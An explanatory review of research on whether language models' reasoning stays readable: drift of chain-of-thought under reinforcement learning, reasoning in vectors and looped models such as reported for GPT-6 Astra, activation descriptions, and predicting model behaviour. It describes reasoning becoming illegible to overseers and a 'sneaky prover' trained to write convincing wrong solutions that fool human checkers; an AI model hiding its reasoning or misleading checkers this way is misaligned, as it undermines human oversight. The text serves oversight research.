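
They prove that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only correct answers, but does have one when a model learns from fixed examples. The first result agrees with the string-swapping argument, since in both the reward places no condition on the words between question and answer. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may require giving up some performance.

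That conclusion does not follow from the proof. Their definition covers the answers as well as the reasoning, and people sometimes answer incorrectly. A model that always answered correctly would therefore have infinite drift, even if it wrote all its reasoning in plain English. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model solves problems too hard for people while writing the same reasoning people would write, the words must have changed meaning. But a model could instead write new reasoning in ordinary language, as a mathematician does in a new proof.

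Their experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, then showed other models part of each solution without the question and had them guess the final answer. This measures whether another model, not a person, can follow the working. For Llama and Gemma, the working was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

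Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, so the researchers suggest that drift accompanies new skills. This is plausible but not established, since they tested only three models on one set of problems. Poor reasoning could also explain some of the result. In their example of drift, a model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which could be a mistake rather than a new use of words.

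Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following one another than models from separate supervised runs did. If each run drifts differently, a second model trained on the same data may not interpret the first reliably.

Larger models have produced stranger text. While evaluating GPT-5, METR found a passage in its reasoning made up of disconnected fragments, including "Ear illusions". Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who reads the reasoning of unreleased models for safety tests, described the same pattern in an interview summarised by 凤凰网科技. During training, words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" became far more common than in normal English. Schoen estimated that they had roughly their ordinary meaning a third of the time and no clear meaning otherwise.

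Jose (2025), whose work Sullivan and Koller describe, removed unreadable passages from the reasoning of leading models and found that performance fell considerably. The passages were helping the models, either through information in the words or through the extra computation that more tokens allow. Some unreadable text may still be left over from training and do nothing.

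## Does passing through language limit what a model can represent?

A model might drift away from ordinary English because English is an inefficient way to store its intermediate work. How much it loses by keeping to English depends on how many bits a text can carry, what the text helps the model compute, and whether words exist for the things the model represents. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

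### How many bits fit in a description?

If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 150,000, one token can carry at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17 bits. A text of 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,600 bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly eight times as much as the text can carry.

That figure overstates the information in the activation. The last few bits of each number are mostly rounding noise, and many of the numbers rise and fall together. The input also sets a ceiling. The model computes an activation h from its input x by a fixed calculation, so h cannot contain more information than x does:

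H(h) ≤ H(x)

An activation at the end of a 100-token message therefore holds at most about 1,700 bits. A description that quoted the message would let anyone who could run the model recover all of that information, though it would not tell a reader what the model had worked out from it. Capacity is therefore not the main obstacle for short inputs. For an input of 100,000 tokens, this ceiling no longer guarantees that the activation's information will fit in a description of reasonable length.

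The figure for text is also too high, because grammar and context make most words in fluent prose easy to predict. If the preceding words leave the equivalent of eight equally likely options for the next token, that token carries 3 bits, and 500 such tokens carry 1,500 bits. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning in vectors, argues that most tokens in a written chain of thought keep the text coherent and add little content. A KL penalty that keeps a description close to ordinary prose also limits how many bits it can carry.

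How many bits a description needs depends on its purpose. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, and the 128-token descriptions in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* did this correctly 95.7% of the time. Rebuilding the activation takes far more. In the hardest case, all 4,096 numbers vary independently, by equal amounts, along a bell curve. The smallest number of bits that can achieve a given FVE is then

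4,096 × ½ log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

| FVE | Bits needed in the hardest case |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.7 | 3,600 |
| 0.9 | 6,800 |
| 0.99 | 13,600 |

NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 with readable text that probably carries fewer than 3,600 bits, so real activations must be more predictable than the table assumes. The table also shows that each tenfold reduction in the remaining error takes another 6,800 bits, so a text of this length can't reproduce an activation exactly, even if it is made of random tokens.

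### What written steps add

In a chain of thought, the text also serves as working memory, which lets a model carry out more steps in sequence than its layers allow. For example, a model tracking five cups through many swaps can write down their order after each swap, so it has to do only one easy step at a time.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on the number of steps relative to the length of the input.

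| Written steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can compute, including the cups, but nothing beyond a class called the context-sensitive languages |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

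The proof of what the model can do works by having it simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises the approach, the written tokens record the machine's state and memory, and the model carries out one step of the machine each time it writes. So t written steps are enough for t steps of computation. A few steps add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a specific problem for which log n steps would help.

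Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied models with coarser arithmetic, in which each number has the same few bits regardless of input length. Without written steps, such a model can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that excludes majority vote. With T steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as the cups, and found that shallow models could solve them with written steps, while models without written steps needed many layers or failed.

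These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation, and they let the precision of the numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Li and colleagues let the size of the activations grow logarithmically too. The gain from n steps is certain in the coarser setting, but in Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, the claim that n steps add any power depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

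A model can therefore compute more by writing intermediate tokens than by answering at once. But the proofs do not require those tokens to be English. The models in these constructions write records of a machine's state, and a reader who did not know the encoding would not recognise them as reasoning about the question.

### Holding several branches at once

Each written step commits the model to one token. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the method feeds the model's last activation back in as its next input, in place of a word. Training starts from written reasoning and replaces the steps one by one with these "continuous thoughts".

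*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why continuous thoughts could help. Suppose a map of one-way roads has R leading to A and B, A to C, B to D, and D to T, and the model must work out which one of T and U a driver starting at R can reach. A continuous thought can blend the vectors for several places, so each pass through the model adds every place one road beyond those already in the blend.

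| Step | One branch at a time, in words | Places blended in the continuous thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | R, A, B |
| 2 | C, a dead end | R, A, B, C, D |
| 3 | Back to B | R, A, B, C, D, T |
| 4 | D | |
| 5 | T | |

After three thoughts, the blend contains T but not U, which answers the question. In general, a two-layer transformer needs only as many thoughts as there are roads on the shortest route between the two places farthest apart. The best method known for a fixed-depth transformer that writes tokens takes on the order of n² steps for n places. On a map of 100 places, none more than 10 roads apart, that means 10 thoughts compared with roughly 10,000 written steps.

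The paper compares two known methods and leaves open whether there is a better method that uses written steps. Text can also hold several branches by listing them, although the list grows with the number of branches. If a vector blends too many places, they become impossible to separate unless the vector gets longer. The paper therefore establishes that vectors have an advantage in speed, but it does not show that they can solve problems that written steps cannot.

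### Vectors and text in practice

Early methods for reasoning in vectors were much less accurate than written reasoning. In January 2026, *ReGuLaR* attributed this to errors that build up from one vector to the next when no tokens anchor the reasoning. A written "7" is exactly 7 when the model reads it back, so it doesn't carry small errors forward. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Coconut solved 20.5% of a set of grade-school word problems and ReGuLaR's method solved 34.9%.

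By October the gap had narrowed. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) timed several methods with small models, running one question at a time on a single processor.

| Method | Accuracy, as a share of written reasoning's | Speed, compared with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 94% | 2.0 times |
| PCCoT | 91% | 3.9 times |
| The paper's own method | 97% | 3.9 times |

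Some commercial tasks lose even less. In the product recommendation system described in the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), replacing about 2,840 tokens of written reasoning with 10 vectors lowered one measure of quality from 0.351 to 0.346 and raised another from 0.064 to 0.065. Much of the reasoning text may have been unnecessary for this task, since the model only had to choose a recommendation rather than derive an exact answer.

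Harder problems still seem to benefit from text. *LaTER* (2026) warns that reasoning in vectors can hurt tasks that require symbolic checking, so it has a model explore in vectors first and then write out a check. Without extra training, this raised Qwen3-14B's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 70.0% to 73.3% and cut the average number of tokens from 15,730 to 10,661. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to one problem, but the one-third reduction in tokens is substantial. After training, the score was 80.0%.

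*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) also found that the two kinds of reasoning work well together. Its model runs its layers twice before writing each token. On difficult benchmarks, combining the second run with written reasoning improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. A plausible reason is that written reasoning divides a problem into steps and the second run improves each step. If so, developers who want the best performance have a reason to add reasoning in vectors but so far have little reason to give up written reasoning.

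### Has a leading model moved its reasoning out of text?

The reports about GPT-6 Astra concern this kind of combination. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth and traces the claim to one anonymous source.

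Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open looped model. It runs each token through its 22 blocks of layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 blocks with the weights of 22. Unlike Coconut, a looped model does not carry a vector forward in place of a word. It can still write an ordinary chain of thought, and it needs one for long reasoning.

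OpenAI has not confirmed the report. The general account of training in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the models produce a long chain of thought but does not mention loops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on social media that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Raschka thinks it probably does, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

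If the statement is accurate, the change is small compared with what writing adds. Suppose one pass through GPT-4 takes 100 sequential steps. Doubling the depth would give 200, while writing 1,000 tokens would give up to 100,000. Hashim similarly concludes that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. However, the factor of two does not measure how much Astra can do in a single pass. Astra's results without written steps were far better than those of earlier models, and training can teach a model to use the same depth more effectively.

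Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that much of the models' capability still comes from written reasoning, but that better pretraining is making them "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Pachocki has access to the evidence and a stake in how the public sees it. This account agrees with the outside tests of Astra.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that several researchers were more worried about what would follow Astra. They feared that it would make the technique normal and that other companies would take it further. The incentive to do so looks modest so far. Raschka cites SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models matched for computation and memory. It estimated that looping saves 7% to 18% of the training computation needed to reach the same quality.

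### What descriptions leave out

A description long enough to include what a reader wants to know may still omit it. One way to measure this is to compare a description of an activation with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The probe learns from labelled examples to answer one question, such as whether a text is positive or negative. Chalnev trained probes for six questions and had GPT-5 answer the same questions from written descriptions. These are the results for activations at the last token.

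| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Man or woman, in a biography? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| About sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe did better every time, but it had the advantage of being trained to answer one question the researcher had chosen in advance, whereas the description had to cover, in 128 tokens, whatever anyone might ask. A probe's success also shows only that the information is in the activation, not that the model uses it.

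A shortage of words was not the cause either. English has names for languages, and when Chalnev added text in several languages to the training data, the last figure rose to 78.5%. In another test, the model read arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" before giving an answer. A probe could always find the first digit of a two-digit answer in the activation, but the descriptions never stated the whole answer correctly and mostly gave the same few numbers, such as 5, 10 and 12. English can express "28", so the system that wrote the descriptions had failed to extract the number.

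EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to replace part of a model with English. It started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary. This one had 131,000 features, with about 50 of them active at a time. A language model had written an interpretation of each feature. If the interpretations were good enough, another model could use them to predict which features should be active in a text, and how strongly, and rebuild the activation from those predictions.

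The attempt failed at each stage. Using the better of two sets of interpretations, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 42% of the active features. It correctly ruled out about 90% of the inactive ones, but with 131,000 features, the other 10% amounted to about 13,000 false alarms, compared with only 50 active features. Its estimates of how strongly a feature was active correlated at only 0.16 with the true values. Replacing the whole encoder with these predictions almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

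The strongest features were the easiest to recognise, and they account for most of the features' combined effect. Llama also did better when it was told how reliable each interpretation was, recognising 58% of active features. A version of Llama almost nine times larger recognised 44% without that information. Poor interpretations therefore explain part of the failure. The results for strength are more relevant to language itself, because a phrase that names a topic doesn't specify how much each mention of the topic should count. A writer could include that number, but only if they knew it.

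### Concepts without words

These experiments show that current systems describe activations badly, but they do not show that English could not describe them. Hewitt and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing vocabulary is too limited and that people will need new words for the concepts machines use.

A concept without its own word is usually still easy to express if it has a short definition. English has no word for the average colour saturation of five particular pixels, but a sentence with coordinates and a formula specifies it exactly. Concepts with no short definition, such as a pattern made up of thousands of faint cues, are harder to express. People have the same problem describing faces. A page of description rarely lets a stranger pick someone out of a crowd, though a name is enough for anyone who has met that person.

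A new word for a machine concept would work like a name. It would add few bits to the text because readers would already have learned its meaning from examples, and it would mean nothing to those who hadn't. People would also have to keep checking that the model still used the word in the same way. Reasoning models already use words such as "marinade" in odd ways, and nobody has been able to learn what most of those uses mean. Deliberately coined words would at least come with examples. They seem most useful for a few very important concepts, since nobody could learn 131,000 of them.

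### When a narrow channel helps

Losing information can also be an advantage, because a system that cannot store every detail of its examples has to find a rule. Suppose it looks for a description of k bits that fits m random examples. A rule that is wrong in a share ε of all cases will fit them all with probability (1 − ε)^m at most, and there are no more than 2^k rules to choose from. The chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is therefore at most

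2^k · (1 − ε)^m

With 1,000 examples, a description of 60 bits and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 1 in 16,000, so a description this short that fits the examples will almost certainly be right more than 95% of the time on new cases of the same kind. With 1,000 bits, the formula gives a number far above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

The argument holds only if the descriptions keep the same meaning while the system searches for one that fits. Latent-language learning meets this condition, but with only four example pictures the formula gives no useful guarantee. The method's advantage over others must come mainly from the choice of English, which has short descriptions for the kinds of concept people put into such puzzles. This bias would do harm on a task whose true rule had no short English description.

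Jin and colleagues compare words and vectors most directly. When they changed one link in a network puzzle so that the answer changed, the model that wrote out its steps switched to the new answer 73% of the time. Coconut and CODI, which reason in vectors, switched only 17% and 4% of the time, even though Coconut was the most accurate on ordinary puzzles. General confusion does not explain Coconut's low rate, because it was still right 97% of the time on edits that left the answer unchanged.

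Late in training, Coconut seems to have learned a shortcut that works on ordinary puzzles. As training replaced its second and third written steps with vectors, its accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the rate at which it switched fell from 70% to 28%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was using its vectors to search all the branches at once, although *Reasoning by Superposition* reports that the models in its experiments learned to do this.

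The result favors written steps, but perhaps not because they are in words. Written steps in the training data guide the model on what it should have worked out by each point, and Coconut loses this guidance as vectors replace the text. When Jin and colleagues restored it by training each vector to match the step it had replaced, the model followed the changed links more often in the later stages of training. The task also matters, because on mathematics problems where the model had to produce a number instead of choosing between two options, Coconut's answers depended increasingly on its vectors as training went on, though it was less accurate than the model that wrote out its steps.

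## Can readers predict a model better from its text?

An advantage of text over vectors is that people can read it. But reading it helps them understand a model only if they can then correctly predict what the model will do. Researchers can test this by showing someone a model's answer and explanation, changing the question, and asking them to predict the model's new answer.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who takes this to be the model's reasoning will expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction, even though the model's first answer was right. If it answers yes, the explanation is accurate about the model, even though it is false that all birds can fly.

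Someone who had not seen the explanation might also have predicted a no for penguins, because capable models usually answer correctly that penguins can't fly. A full test therefore compares predictions made with and without the text, as Hase and colleagues did. However, their observers predicted the same answer that the text explained, and that answer could appear in the text. Copying it helps much less when observers have to predict the model's answer to a different question.

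### Sensible explanations that mislead

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. Language models wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation. For the yes-or-no questions, three people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied to each related question. GPT-4 made these judgments for the reply task, after the researchers found that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows how often the implied answer matched the model's actual answer.

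| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, explanation before the answer | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions, explanation after the answer | 76.8% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply, explanation before the answer | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| Choosing a reply, explanation after the answer | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Explanations written before the answer were no better guides than explanations written afterwards, although only the former could have influenced the answer.

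In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. But when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, it answered no. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it misleads readers about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

People also rated how plausible each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with how well the explanation predicted the model's other answers (0.012), while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. The paper concludes that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more predictive of the model's behavior. However, each correlation compared only four explanations, and each explanation's score depended on about six related questions, so noise could hide a modest link between plausibility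 and predictive accuracy.

The study also lacks a comparison with readers who saw no explanation, so it cannot show how much the explanations helped. It does show that their content matters, because the match rate fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen.

### Predicting unexpected behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues made the missing comparison, using behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a computer program and wrote that the call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

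Their system, CHIVE, finds such cases automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them written by real users, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For each behaviour, the researchers turn as many as four of these experiments into claims that a particular edit will change how often it occurs. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by no more than 15.

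A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read Gemma's transcripts and estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims was true. In other runs, it could also use one of three tools that describe Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. Two other predictors took the same test. The scores measure how often a predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one.

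| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, or when Opus could make more queries. By contrast, an NLA did help to expose a planted motive in the audit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted motive stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt, while the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually some detail of the prompt.

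### Why did the descriptions not help?

The descriptions may lack the information needed for prediction, the predictor may fail to use it, or the transcript may already contain it. The evidence suggests all three contributed.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the detail the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The descriptions that Opus requested stated this link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

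Activations may also contain little about what a model would do with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge read an NLA description and decide whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answer. Neither their improved NLA nor longer training raised the judge's score by much, though both helped on other tests. They suggest that the activations may not contain the information. This is plausible because an activation records the model's state for one prompt, while the model's response to another prompt also depends on its weights.

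Opus, the predictor, changed its verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones when given the NLA's descriptions, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. When a description didn't mention a cause, Opus may have taken that as evidence that there wasn't one. If so, a better reader could predict more accurately from the same text.

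That reader might still learn little beyond what the transcript already showed. Descriptions contained at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the clues were somewhat informative. But adding the clues to the prediction from the transcript improved the prediction's score by only 0.001.

The descriptions are more useful to a reader who has no transcript. Lek and colleagues gave a judge only an NLA description and asked whether the model would answer the user, refuse or ask for clarification. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released, the judge scored 65% to 84% on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally. This is consistent with the CHIVE result, because a reader who has the conversation may be able to predict the same behaviour without the description.

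The causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with NLAs, such as the training examples behind the switch into Russian, may also be guessable without NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues described four of these behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes of each. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions may have hinted at the causes, since the people who wrote them already knew the answers.

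CHIVE tests only behaviour that someone can explain by editing the prompt, which makes an NLA unnecessary. NLAs are meant for questions that prompt edits can't check, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. The result does not show that NLAs fail on those questions, but it removes one reason to trust them there.

Written reasoning may be more useful to a predictor than descriptions of activations. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing, the score from the transcript alone was 0.87, though on a different set of claims. The reasoning could still mislead. In one case, Qwen had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which it described as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

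### Can a model learn to predict itself?

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on CHIVE's claims about the models' own behaviour. The trained models predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus did from the same transcripts. To make the comparison missing from Cheah and colleagues' study, the researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of the two. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own processing. Other researchers have found that models do have an advantage in predicting themselves in tests with planted hints, so whether they have such access remains an open question.

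When models were trained to explain their behaviour in prose, the explanations helped weaker readers predict the effects of edits but made stronger readers' predictions worse, because they were specific and confident but often wrong. Stronger readers could already predict well from the transcript, so believing a wrong explanation hurt their predictions more. Karvonen and colleagues note that Mayne and colleagues (2026) reported a positive result, but for models explaining how they had classified structured data, which may be an easier task.

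### How much can people follow?

The readers in these experiments were mostly language models, which can check hundreds of descriptions without tiring. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports a test in which 125 people looked at photographs and predicted which of four scenes a model would name. Some received lists of concepts and marked which were in each photograph. For each scene, the software added up the model's weights for the marked concepts, and the scene with the highest total counted as the person's prediction. Others saw ten example images for each scene instead.

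| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46 seconds |
| Example images | | 60.0% | 12 seconds |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts would have given the right prediction, so all the errors in the first three rows came from people misjudging what a photograph contained. People spent more time on longer lists without predicting any better, and they did almost as well with example images as with any list. The researchers recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, whereas Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 and LaBo's has 10,000.

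A user of a concept bottleneck model can read the concept scores for the current image. But to predict what the model will do with a new image, the user has to judge the concepts by eye, as the people in this experiment did.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared the chains of thought that help a model most with those that people find clearest. They trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text to answer questions about events that overlap in time. DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four. They also had 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, rate five examples from 1 to 5.

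| Text | "Helped me understand why the model acted or concluded the way it did" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Relevant facts selected by a program | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The ratings show what people find easy to read, but are poor evidence of what they learn about a model. The highest rating for understanding the model's conclusion went to text assembled by a simple program, not to any model's reasoning. The study did not ask anyone to predict what a model would do.

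The researchers also trained models on examples with wrong reasoning and correct answers. When asked where a man had worked while he also had a job at a certain university, one of these models cited his work at an air force college in 1959, then correctly answered that he had worked at a museum in Armenia. Someone who saw only the reasoning would have predicted the college. On this set of questions, the two smallest models were more accurate after training on wrong reasoning than on correct reasoning, though an eight-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate. This extends the same research group's maze results to models that had already learned English.

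### Training a model to write for a reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model with rewards only for correct answers. The model became much better at grade-school mathematics, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training progressed.

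The researchers then used a training game with three roles:

- a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct
- a helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier
- a sneaky prover earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier

One larger model plays both provers. In each round, the verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, so it learns to catch mistakes that earlier verifiers missed. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as powerful as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds.

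Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively.

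Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form a verifier can check. In their experiment with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, but they acknowledge this may be partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. They have not tested whether people find the translations easier to check.

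Both methods help a reader judge whether an answer is right. As Kirchner and colleagues note, this differs from showing how the model reached it. A translation is written after the solver has finished, so it cannot have influenced the answer. This does not matter to a student checking a calculation, but an auditor would learn little about how the solver behaves on other problems.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

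The sneaky prover shows how the same skill can mislead people. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that misrepresented a phrase in the question. Contractors caught fewer of these wrong solutions as training went on, although training used only the small verifier. The researchers warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

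The contractors always saw a worked solution, so the pilot cannot measure how much the explanation increased their trust in a wrong answer. It does suggest that text optimised to convince a small model can also become more convincing to people, even when its conclusion is false.

Unlike the contractors, the verifiers were trained on the sneaky solutions, and they became harder to fool. After the first round, the researchers tried three attacks on a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, and none succeeded within the training time allowed. A warning from such a verifier might help a person with 45 seconds to check an answer more than a clearer explanation would.
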